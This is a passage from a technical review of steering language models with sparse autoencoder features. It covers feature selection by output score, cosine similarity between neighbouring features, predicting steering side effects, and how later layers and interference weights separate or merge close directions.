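Choosing features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well a steered text expresses a concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the benchmark's published scores for sparse autoencoders, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores. The filtered averages exclude every concept whose feature had an output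 score below 0.1. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

This distinction could have explained the poor selectivity in the four-concept experiment, where Mueller and colleagues chose features by what the features detected. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. They estimated this effect by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the probe's score with respect to that activation. Steering these features changed the log-odds much more, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

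A feature's output score depends on its decoder direction and the steering strength, but not directly on its encoder direction. Two features with almost the same decoder direction should therefore have almost the same effect when steered equally strongly, even if one activates only on tea and the other only on coffee. Their input scores could still be very different.

### Interpretability and steering success

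In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether easily described features are also the best ones to steer. If they are, researchers could use existing measures of interpretability to choose a dictionary. The study used 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 features each, spanning three language models, five kinds of autoencoder and six levels of sparsity.

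They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a feature's description, which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they used the AxBench ratings for 100 features from each autoencoder. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

Kendall's τ between the autoencoders' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features, and had disappeared by about 520 active features. Among autoencoders of equal sparsity, τ averaged only 0.17, and its confidence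 interval included zero. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparser autoencoders tend to do better on both measures.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when steered, most increased or decreased the model's confidence in its next token predictions. They defined confidence using the average log-probability of the k most likely tokens. The selected features steered about 53% better than features chosen by the output score of Arad and colleagues. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer correlated with steering performance (τ close to 0).

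AxBench rates how well steered text expresses the target concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. It doesn't rate whether steering also changes related concepts, so a tea feature that also made the model mention coffee could still receive full marks if the answer was fluent and relevant. The interpretability score doesn't measure the effects of steering at all, because it is based on the texts that activate a feature.

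### Evidence on similar features

None of these experiments chose features for having similar directions. Mueller and colleagues chose the best feature for each concept value, and there is no particular reason to expect the features for past tense and the science domain to have similar directions. Features for values of the same concept, such as science and news, are more likely to, but both scores exclude these pairs. Duan measured the side effects of 300 features in each of four models, but sampled them by how often they were active. Other researchers have swapped one name for another using dictionaries trained to keep features apart, which is a narrower change than those in the four-concept test.

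No published experiment appears to group pairs of features by cosine similarity, steer each member and measure the effect on both concepts. A few related studies measure how similar the effects of features with high cosine similarity are, but not whether each feature can change its own concept without changing the other.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares features with the direction of a probe for the desired behaviour. Features very similar to the probe direction tended to steer about equally well, even if the usual statistical ranking placed them low. The paper suggests treating these features as parts of a split concept and using them together. This works well for strengthening the shared concept, but it also suggests that steering only one of the parts would be hard.

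*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) starts from one key feature in layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and finds the most similar features in other layers. These features tended to be less similar to the key feature, and to have weaker steering effects, the farther they were from layer 28. Adding the key feature's own direction in earlier layers still had a strong effect, so the weaker results seem to come from the change in direction and not only from the change of layer, although this is a single example.

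Another example suggests that features with similar decoder directions don't always have similar steering effects, and vice versa. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) searched a dictionary for the first 2B Gemma model for features similar to a wedding feature, first by decoder direction and then by steering effect. Both searches found features for marriage and wife. Only the search by direction found parents and siblings, and only the search by effect found ceremonies, wedding invitations, and bride and groom. The researchers judged by eye which features belonged to the group, so the example doesn't show how common such differences are.

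*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) measures whether features have similar directions separately from whether they have similar effects. It pairs features from autoencoders trained with different random seeds on DINOv2, an image model, and tests whether removing either feature of a pair changes the output in the same way. The share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share of pairs with high cosine similarity, and notes that the same comparison applies to steering.

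### A direct test on close pairs

A direct test would start with pairs of features from several ranges of cosine similarity, for example near 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) provides two useful measures, a feature's highest cosine similarity to any other feature and its average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. The average helps identify features with many moderately close neighbours, whose effects can add up. Pairs in different ranges should be matched on how often their features activate and how strongly they affect the output. Features that never activate should be left out, since some of the closest pairs in public dictionaries contain one.

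Each pair would also need four sets of texts, containing only the first concept, only the second, both, and neither. A researcher could use them to train a separate probe for each concept in a late layer, without either probe relying on the other concept. Because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, the test should also measure what the model writes. For tea and coffee, it could measure the probability of words that fit only one of the drinks.

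The main measurement needs only two pushes of equal length, one along each decoder direction. Let $\Delta_{12}$ now be the change in coffee after the tea push, and $\Delta_{22}$ the change in coffee after the coffee push. Their ratio, $\Delta_{12}/\Delta_{22}$, is the cross-effect of tea on coffee. Both changes come from the same probe, so its scale cancels out, which avoids the problem of comparing log-odds for different concepts. For small pushes, the geometry predicts the following values:

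| How later layers read coffee | Cross-effect at c = 0.3 | Cross-effect at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the coffee decoder direction | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Halfway towards the dual direction | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Along the dual direction | 0 | 0 |
| Without distinguishing tea from coffee | 1 | 1 |

The researcher should measure the cross-effect in the other direction too, because the two may differ.

A control with artificial directions would make the results easier to interpret. For each pair, the researcher would create random directions with the same cosine similarity to coffee as the tea direction has:

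$$u = c\,d_2 + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\;q$$

where q is a random unit vector perpendicular to $d_2$. For small pushes, the effect of q on the coffee reading averages out to zero over many random choices, so the average cross-effect of u is c, whichever way the model reads coffee. If tea has a clearly smaller cross-effect than these directions, the model's coffee readers must tilt away from tea in particular. An equal cross-effect would mean that the model gives coffee no special protection against tea.

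The test should then increase the steering strength gradually, because a pair of features that separates well at low strength may not at the strength needed to change the output. Comparisons between pairs should use steering strengths that change the target concept by the same amount, since the same strength can have very different effects on different pairs.

Probes for two concepts would miss side effects on everything else. Duan's measure of collateral spread could help detect these. It counts how many features in a later layer's dictionary change by more than a threshold after steering, and divides this by the size of the change in the model's token scores. A low count wouldn't prove that steering left the neighbouring concept, coffee, unaffected, because coffee features could be among the few that changed. The researcher would have to check the later layer's coffee features separately.

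Suppression needs a separate test on texts that contain both concepts. The researcher would clamp the tea feature to zero and check whether the model still treats the text as being about coffee, then repeat the test by projecting out the tea direction instead. As in the earlier example, projection should reduce the coffee reading more than clamping does if later layers read coffee along its decoder direction.

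The researcher should also report results separately for each cause of closeness. Two halves of a split concept may have a cross-effect near 1, and mixing such pairs with pairs like tea and coffee could make steering failures caused by the choice of dictionary appear to be caused by the angle between features.

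## Predicting side effects from a feature's neighbours

Measuring a cross-effect directly requires steering the feature at several strengths on many texts, which takes a lot of computation when a dictionary has tens of thousands of features. Two studies from 2026 test whether a feature's neighbours can be used to predict which features will steer with few side effects. *Look Before You Steer* reports that features with many close neighbours tend to need smaller pushes. Duan reports that, in some models, such features also disturb more of what the later layers compute.

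### Measures available before steering

Two of the measures use only the dictionary. One is the feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature. The other, neighbour density, is its average cosine similarity with its 50 nearest neighbours. The two can differ a lot. A feature with one neighbour at 0.8 and 49 at 0.1 has a density of only 0.11, which is lower than that of a feature whose 50 nearest neighbours are all at 0.3. Duan's version, called crowding, uses absolute values, so it also counts nearly opposite directions as close.

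Measuring co-activation requires running the model on text, but not steering it. *Look Before You Steer* averages the correlation between a feature's activation and the activations of the features most often active with it. Duan counts the features that co-activate with a given feature and measures how evenly the co-activation is spread among them.

The last measure is the feature's direct effect on the logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token. Arad and colleagues used nearly the same calculation to make their lists of 20 tokens. The norm of the full vector of effects measures how strongly the feature would change the logits if there were no other layers in between.

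None of these measures takes into account how the intermediate layers respond to a push. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that a statistic based on observed activations and outputs cannot, in general, determine the effect of steering. Two models can behave identically on every observed activation, and so have the same statistic, yet respond differently to a push in a direction along which those activations never varied. Decoder cosines contain even less information about the response, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without using the model's outputs. If they predict steering effects, it is because of some regularity in trained models, which only experiments can establish.

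In one example, Guo and colleagues use the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical ranking put one feature first and another 23rd. Removing the top feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as long. They chose this example after seeing their overall results.

The gradient of the output closely predicted both changes. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt and gives the effect of a small push along any direction. Across four combinations of model and dictionary, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of cases where there was an effect. A linear probe was right in 17 to 35% of those cases. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is active only on earlier tokens.

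### Crowded features need smaller pushes

*Look Before You Steer* defines a feature's steering cost as the smallest α that raises the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. The researchers tested eight positive values of α, from 0.25 to 20, on 100 prompts from a safety benchmark. They used only features that were active more often on such prompts than on neutral text and that measurably changed the output when steered. This left 75 to 300 features for each combination of model, layer and dictionary.

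Most of these features were much less similar to their neighbours than tea and coffee are at c = 0.8. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature's similarity to its closest neighbour averaged 0.39 in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.55 in one of 65,536. The average neighbour density was 0.19 in the smaller dictionary and 0.32 in the larger one.

The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and the steering strength needed to reach the ten-point threshold. A negative value means that features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength. Some features never reached the threshold at any strength, so the table gives the correlation both without and with them.

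| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Never reached threshold | Correlation without these | Correlation with these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Same layer, larger dictionary | 77% | 11% | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.51 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 92% | – | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.55 | −0.52 |
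| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 13% | about 0 | +0.28 |

A feature's highest cosine similarity to another feature gave similar results. In the Gemma models, steering features with close neighbours usually caused fewer side effects. This relationship was weaker in Llama and strongest in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, where almost every feature reached the threshold.

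The features that never reached it don't fit the simple account, in which having few neighbours gives a feature larger side effects. On that account, they should be the most isolated features, and including them should strengthen the correlation. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, including the 27 such features weakens the correlation from −0.51 to −0.22, so they can't have been unusually isolated. In Qwen3-8B, the features that never reached it had closer neighbours than the rest, the opposite of what the Gemma results would suggest. The researchers attribute the Qwen result to how that model's dictionary was trained.

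The method also failed at the deepest layers. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, steering often produced incoherent text and the correlation was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to how they scaled their pushes, which made the same α about 2.5 times as strong there as at layer 22. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, nearly half the features would have needed a stronger push than the researchers tried.

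Even where the correlation is clear, it orders features only roughly. A regression on highest similarity, neighbour density and co-activation explained at most 7% of the variance in log α for held-out features. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, it explained 2.5%, although a rank correlation of −0.55 would normally correspond to something closer to 30%. The researchers attribute this to the coarse set of α values. Predictions were somewhat better at separating features with an α of 3 or less from those with a higher α. Given one feature from each group, they ranked the pair correctly 61 to 82% of the time in the main Gemma conditions, compared with 50% by chance.

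The way refusals were counted adds more uncertainty. A keyword search for phrases such as "I cannot" found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, although 98% of those it found were real. The researchers argue that the true correlations are probably stronger because the missed refusals weakened the measured ones. That holds only if the misses are unrelated to a feature's neighbours. If crowded features tend to produce stock phrases and isolated ones produce politer refusals, the keyword search would create part of the correlation.

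Co-activation predicted little in this study, but the test was weak because 59 of the 75 features in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20 were never active on the 99 prompts used to measure co-activation. A single steered run at α = 1 was more informative. In the larger Gemma 2 2B dictionary, the change in refusals at that strength correlated at −0.34 with the side effects of steering, compared with −0.44 for neighbour density.

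*Look Before You Steer* leaves to future work the question of whether cheap features have more side effects. This question matters particularly for refusal, because *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more resistant to attempts to get around its safety training but systematically lowered its performance on several unrelated benchmarks.

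### Stability and collateral spread

Duan measured side effects in GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 features from each. Duan added each feature's decoder vector at a strength of α = 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some activated it weakly or not at all.

Stability measures whether the push changes the logits in the same way in different contexts. Let $g_k$ be the change in the logits in context k, and $\bar{g}$ the average change over n contexts. Then

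$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k |\cos(g_k, \bar{g})|$$

A score of 1 means that all the changes lie along one line. Unrelated changes still score above 0, because each one is part of the average. If they are perpendicular and equally long, the score is 1/√n. Duan also reports a signed version, which counts changes in opposite directions as inconsistent.

Duan measured collateral spread by counting the later features whose activation changed by more than 0.05, then dividing the average count by the average length of $g_k$. The count includes later features that represent the intended concept, so steering tea may raise it just by activating a later tea feature. High stability doesn't show that coffee is unaffected either, because a push that raises both drinks by the same amount in every context is perfectly stable.

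The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2, crowding best predicted how many later features changed (correlation 0.47). In Pythia, the direct effect on the logits best predicted this number (0.39), while crowding best predicted stability (−0.36); more crowded features tended to be less stable. In Gemma, the length of the encoder vector best predicted signed stability (0.35). In Llama, the direct effect on the logits best predicted the number of changed features (0.46), and the length of the decoder vector best predicted signed stability (0.37).

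The Llama correlations may partly reflect differences in steering strength. The Llama dictionary stores decoder vectors of different lengths, and the experiment adds them as stored, so longer vectors steer more strongly and have larger direct effects on the logits. In the other three dictionaries, all decoder vectors have the same length.

Side effects are partly predictable, but crowding, or a feature's closeness to its neighbours, predicts them better in some dictionaries than in others. Duan trained a regression on some features and tested it on the rest. With crowding as the only predictor, the correlation between the predicted and actual number of changed features was 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.17 in Gemma and about −0.05 in Pythia. Combining all the measures except activation strength raised the correlation to 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.61 in Pythia, and gave 0.63 in Llama.

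Co-activation did better here than in *Look Before You Steer*, at least in Llama. After Duan controlled for effect size and activation strength, co-activation predicted the remaining variation in signed stability with a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the geometric measures. In a larger Llama dictionary, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.11.

In a more practical test, Duan trained a model to screen for features that combine high stability with low collateral spread, applied it to features held out from training, and compared the predicted clean features with the predicted messy ones on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features. The GPT-2 predictions used only geometric measures, and the others used every measure except activation strength. Asterisks mark differences that are statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons.

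| Model | Stability: clean | Stability: messy | Collateral spread: clean | Collateral spread: messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61* | 0.54 | 3.49* | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.88* | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43* | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,768 features | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21* | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 features | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

GPT-2 was the only model in which screening worked on both outcomes, stability and collateral spread. The difference in collateral spread was not significant under the stricter of two corrections, and it disappeared when the steering strength doubled to α = 2, while the difference in stability remained. Pythia's clean features were more stable but did not have significantly less collateral spread. Gemma's clean features had about 4% less collateral spread, and their effects on the logits were slightly larger, which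 may explain some of the difference. The smaller Llama dictionary gave the clearest reduction in collateral spread, about 26%, with effects of equal size in the two groups. With the larger Llama dictionary, neither difference was significant. Features selected from that dictionary using only the predicted direct effect on the logits were more stable, but they did not have less collateral spread.

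Stability was low in Gemma and Llama even for the features that Duan's method predicted to be clean. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar inconsistency at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B by removing features instead of amplifying them. The study used three dictionaries, each with about 65,000 features, and removed one feature at a time in different contexts. Of the 10,632 features that were associated with the country a city is in and active in enough contexts to analyse, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. About 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

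Each removal changes the activation along the same decoder direction, so these differences must arise in later layers. The criteria for a consistent direction were strict, but the result suggests that a single prediction per feature may miss large differences between contexts. For example, removing a tea feature might change how the model handles coffee in a conversation about breakfast but not in a recipe.

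### Why ease of steering is not evidence of precision

*Look Before You Steer* suggests an explanation for the low cost of crowded features. Because a push along $d_i$ also moves the activation along each neighbour's direction, neighbours that promote the same behaviour help to reach the threshold. Suppose that later layers read each feature along its decoder direction, and that feature j contributes to refusal with a weight $b_j$. The refusal score then changes by

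$$\alpha\Big(b_i + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j c_{ij}\Big)$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of features i and j. For an invented example, let the steered feature have a weight of 1 and each of its 50 nearest neighbours a weight of 0.1, and ignore all other features. The goal is to raise the refusal score by 5.

| Neighbour density | α needed | Change in each neighbour's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
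| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

As the density rises, the push gets shorter but moves each neighbour further. Whether the neighbours' movement is a side effect depends on the goal. Someone who wants more refusals of any kind benefits from it, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* adds similar features to the push for this reason. Someone who wants the model to refuse only requests for medical advice would also change 50 other things. If a short push is enough to change a broad measure such as the refusal rate, that is therefore no evidence that the feature is precise, and may even suggest that it is imprecise.

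The experiments show that crowded refusal features tend to have a lower steering cost in Gemma, and that crowded features change more of the later features in GPT-2 and have less stable effects in Pythia. The claim that neighbours cause both the lower cost and the side effects is an inference, and neither study measured steering cost and collateral spread on the same features. *Look Before You Steer* doesn't include the models in which crowding best predicts side effects. Both studies include Gemma 2 2B, but at different layers, and Duan found only a weak relationship between crowding and collateral effects there.

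*Look Before You Steer* offers one piece of evidence for the mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of features with smaller side effects pointed more towards refusal than the neighbours of features with larger side effects, with average cosine similarities of 0.13 and 0.04. But the paper defines the refusal direction as the average of the decoder directions selected for the study. Features in a dense cluster of selected features would be close to that average, and so would their neighbours, whether or not the neighbours contribute to refusal. The features with smaller side effects might also point more towards refusal themselves, in which case their neighbours would not be needed to explain the difference.

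The explanation also assumes that later layers read neighbouring features along overlapping directions. If they used dual directions, there would have to be another reason why crowded features need only a short push. Steering an isolated feature is not necessarily precise either, because it needs a longer push, which has more effect on the many features that are only slightly similar to it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by measuring each feature's steering cost, then measuring its side effects both at that strength and at one fixed low strength. *Look Before You Steer* proposes measuring at these two strengths with tests of scientific reasoning and truthfulness. The experiment could also compare each push with a corrected version, made by removing the part along the neighbours' directions and rescaling the rest to keep the same dot product with $d_i$. If neighbours produce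 part of the effect, the corrected push should cause fewer refusals than the original, even though it is longer.

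## What later layers do with two close directions

The cosine similarity of two similar decoder directions measures their overlap only at the layer where the researcher steers. Each later layer can change that overlap, making the effects of steering more distinct or nearly identical.

### Stretching and shrinking the difference

A layer takes an activation x and returns F(x), which is x plus whatever the layer adds. If a push is small, its effect on the result is nearly proportional to its size:

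$$F(x + \alpha d) \approx F(x) + \alpha J d$$

The matrix $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in $x$. That output includes the copy of $x$ carried forward by the residual stream, so $J$ is the identity matrix if small changes in $x$ don't affect what the layer adds. Small pushes along the tea and coffee directions, $d_1$ and $d_2$, change the output along $Jd_1$ and $Jd_2$, which may be closer together or further apart than $d_1$ and $d_2$.

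The tea direction is the sum of a shared part, $(d_1 + d_2)/2$, and a difference part, $(d_1 - d_2)/2$. The coffee direction is the shared part minus the difference part. These parts are perpendicular, and at c = 0.8 the shared part has length 0.95 and the difference part only 0.32. Suppose that J keeps them perpendicular but stretches the difference part ρ times as much as the shared part. The cosine similarity then becomes

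$$c' = \frac{(1 + c) - \rho^2 (1 - c)}{(1 + c) + \rho^2 (1 - c)}$$

| Relative stretch ρ | New cosine, starting from 0.8 | New cosine, starting from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.63 |

A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 becomes perpendicular when ρ is 3. Six layers could do this if each stretched the difference 1.2 times as much as the shared part. A pair at 0.99 would need a ρ of about 14. If ρ is 0, both pushes change the layer's output in the same way, so nothing computed from that output can depend on which push was applied.

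A real J need not keep the two parts perpendicular. In general, the new cosine similarity is

$$c' = \frac{d_1^\top J^\top J d_2}{\lVert J d_1 \rVert \, \lVert J d_2 \rVert}$$

Stretching is one way a model can come to read coffee along its dual direction. If a component after the layer reads along $Jd_2$, its response to a push before the layer is the push's dot product with $J^\top J d_2$. At ρ = 3, this vector is perpendicular to $d_1$, so steering tea doesn't change the coffee reading. At ρ = 2, steering tea changes that reading 38% as much as steering coffee does.

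Stretching makes the pair easier to tell apart only against errors that arise later. It doesn't help with errors already in the activation, because any part of the remainder e that lies along the difference grows too.

### Measured responses

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured how strongly real layers stretch and shrink some directions. In five of the seven model families they studied, what a layer adds to the residual stream tends to oppose what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern.

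For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the 50 directions that best described what a layer had just added and measured the next layer's response along each. Where the next layer opposed the previous one, the responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. These numbers leave out the copy of the layer's input that the residual stream carries forward. Adding 1 for this copy gives 0 and 1.5, so the next layer erases a push along some directions and lengthens it by half along others. Where the next layer did not oppose the previous one, most pushes passed through nearly unchanged.

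If one layer increased the difference between the tea and coffee directions by half and left their shared part unchanged, their cosine similarity would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the layer erased the difference instead, steering either feature would have the same effect from then on. Patrawala and colleagues didn't test pairs of features, so their results show only that changes of this size occur. They also used the symmetric part of the Jacobian, which gives the layer's response along the direction of the push but not how far the layer turns the push towards other directions.

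The researchers suggest that a layer often adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only millions. They did not test this idea directly. If it is right, a model could treat tea and coffee very differently once the context makes clear which drink the text is about, and much more similarly before that.

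### Thresholds and normalisation

The linear calculation applies only to small pushes. Suppose a later unit's score rises by 1 for each unit of coffee steering and by 0.8 for each unit of tea steering, and the unit outputs only the part of its score above 4.5. At α = 5, the unit outputs 0.5 for coffee and 0 for tea. At α = 10, it outputs 5.5 for coffee and 3.5 for tea, so tea has 64% of coffee's effect. A threshold can therefore keep the effects of two close directions separate at one steering strength but not at a higher one.

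Trained models seem to have such thresholds. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions in which small changes to an activation barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where small changes can affect it a lot. Two changes of the same size in similar directions could therefore have very different effects if only one crosses a boundary.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) gradually moved one activation from ordinary text towards another and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. The output changed slowly near each activation and quickly somewhere in between, so the layers stretch the space between the two. Artificial activations with similar statistics had no such barrier of rapid change between them. The height of the barrier distinguished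 natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is direct evidence that layers separate ordinary activations, but the pairs came from random tokens, which probably differ much more than a text about tea and one about coffee. The lack of a barrier between artificial activations is also a problem for strong steering, because pushing an activation outside its normal range may take it where the layers no longer separate activations this way.

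In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether models respond more readily to a feature's direction than to a mixture of two. They rotated layer 2 activations towards one direction, another direction or a mixture, keeping the activations' length fixed, and measured how much rotation was needed to change a late layer substantially. They summarised the results with an exponent p, which is 2 if the individual directions have no special effect and higher if mixtures need more rotation. For directions representing concepts such as wealth and gender, p was about 2.3 across six models. It was smaller but still above 2 for sparse autoencoder directions, and about 2 for random ones.

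The effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone. The researchers made each pair of directions perpendicular before mixing them, so the experiment doesn't show how the model responds to two close directions.

Normalisation, the rescaling of each activation before a layer reads it, changes the angle between two pushes in a different way. It cancels the part of a small push that lies along the activation itself. If the tea and coffee directions both have a cosine similarity of a with the activation, then after rescaling their similarity to each other is

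$$\frac{c - a^2}{1 - a^2}$$

For c = 0.8, this gives 0.78 at a = 0.3 and 0.61 at a = 0.7. Normalisation therefore separates two pushes noticeably only if the activation already contains a lot of what they share. The residual stream also carries the original push forward without rescaling it.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that a change in an activation's direction grew 24.8 times by the final layer, while an equally large change in its length grew only 7.8 times. The paper attributes part of this gap to normalisation. Two pushes could therefore have effects of very different size just because one mostly lengthens the activation.

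### Interference weights

Superposition also creates useless connections between features. A feature's direct connection to a later unit has strength $r \cdot d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $r$ is the unit's reading direction. Researchers call this dot product a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it as a separate number. If the reading direction for the word "espresso" equals the coffee direction, its virtual weight is 1 from coffee and 0.8 from tea, whether or not tea should make "espresso" more likely.

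In the informal Anthropic note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied such connections in small networks. One network was trained to compress 100 input variables into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Each variable should affect only its own output, but the compression also connected it to other outputs. The researchers compare two definitions of an interference weight. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have without compression. The second is a virtual weight that doesn't improve the network's predictions, so removing it leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it.

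In a second network trained from a different random seed, the useful weights were again large, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first, so comparing two networks could help tell the two kinds apart. In a more complex network, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so size alone was not enough to distinguish them. In another test, some variables never occurred together, and the weights between them varied more than the others and included very large negative ones. This could matter for features such as green tea and black tea, because steering can activate one on a text about the other even if the two never normally activate together.

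In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), also from Anthropic, found interference weights in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the model's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the network's output from its input. They then wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million virtual weights.

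They scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's predictions:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here a lists what the weight contributes to each token's score, p gives the token probabilities, and the average is over training text. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing the weight, so it is positive for a useful weight and negative for a harmful one.

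A large weight can have very low effectiveness. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections make "utions" so unlikely that this weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and the small effect it does have is harmful.

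The most effective weights were almost all helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. This still left tens of millions of weights. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness, so even removing every interference weight would leave a very large number of connections.

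An interference weight that is harmless in ordinary text may matter more under steering. Suppose a tea feature adds 1 to the score of "espresso" and nothing to other tokens. If "espresso" has a probability of 0.0001, the formula gives an effect of 0.00005. If its probability is 0.2, the effect is 0.08, or 1,600 times as large. The connection therefore hardly matters in a text about tea, but steering tea in a text about coffee uses it where "espresso" is already plausible. If tea is rarely active in such texts, training puts little pressure on the model to remove the connection. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness only on training text, so they did not test this.

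### Three meanings of separation

Researchers can mean three different things when they say that later layers separate two features, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What to measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The directions diverge | The angle between the changes that the two pushes cause in a later activation | Whether the output depends on the difference |
| The effects on the output diverge | The difference between the changes in token scores | Which layer separated them |
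| A later dictionary represents them with different features | Which later features each push activates | How far apart the two changes are |

Any of these can be true without the others. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors trained to improve reasoning, points out that perpendicular vectors can still cause the same behaviour. The output can also depend strongly on a small difference that never grew in the residual stream. A later dictionary may assign two nearly identical changes to different features just because they fall on opposite sides of an encoder threshold. Collateral spread, which counts how many features in a later dictionary change, has the same limitation.

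### Effects on the output

If each later layer had the same J in every context, a feature would always change the output in the same direction. In the removal experiments described earlier, Hoang and colleagues found that this is rare for features associated with a city's country. Including a few weaker cases, 14% of eligible features in the ReLU dictionary had effects that spanned just a few directions, compared with 36% in the TopK dictionary and 30% in the Matryoshka one.

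Hoang and colleagues also studied features that support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. Only three of these 239 features had one consistent direction. Most of the rest showed no clear pattern, and 74 had effects scattered over many directions. The lack of one consistent direction makes sense for copying, because the feature has to raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

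A close pair may therefore separate in one context and not in another. Averaging each feature's effects over many contexts before comparing the two features could cancel out large differences. It would be better to steer both features in the same context, measure the angle between their effects, and see how this angle varies across contexts. Hoang and colleagues compared each feature only with itself.

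### Following features from layer to layer

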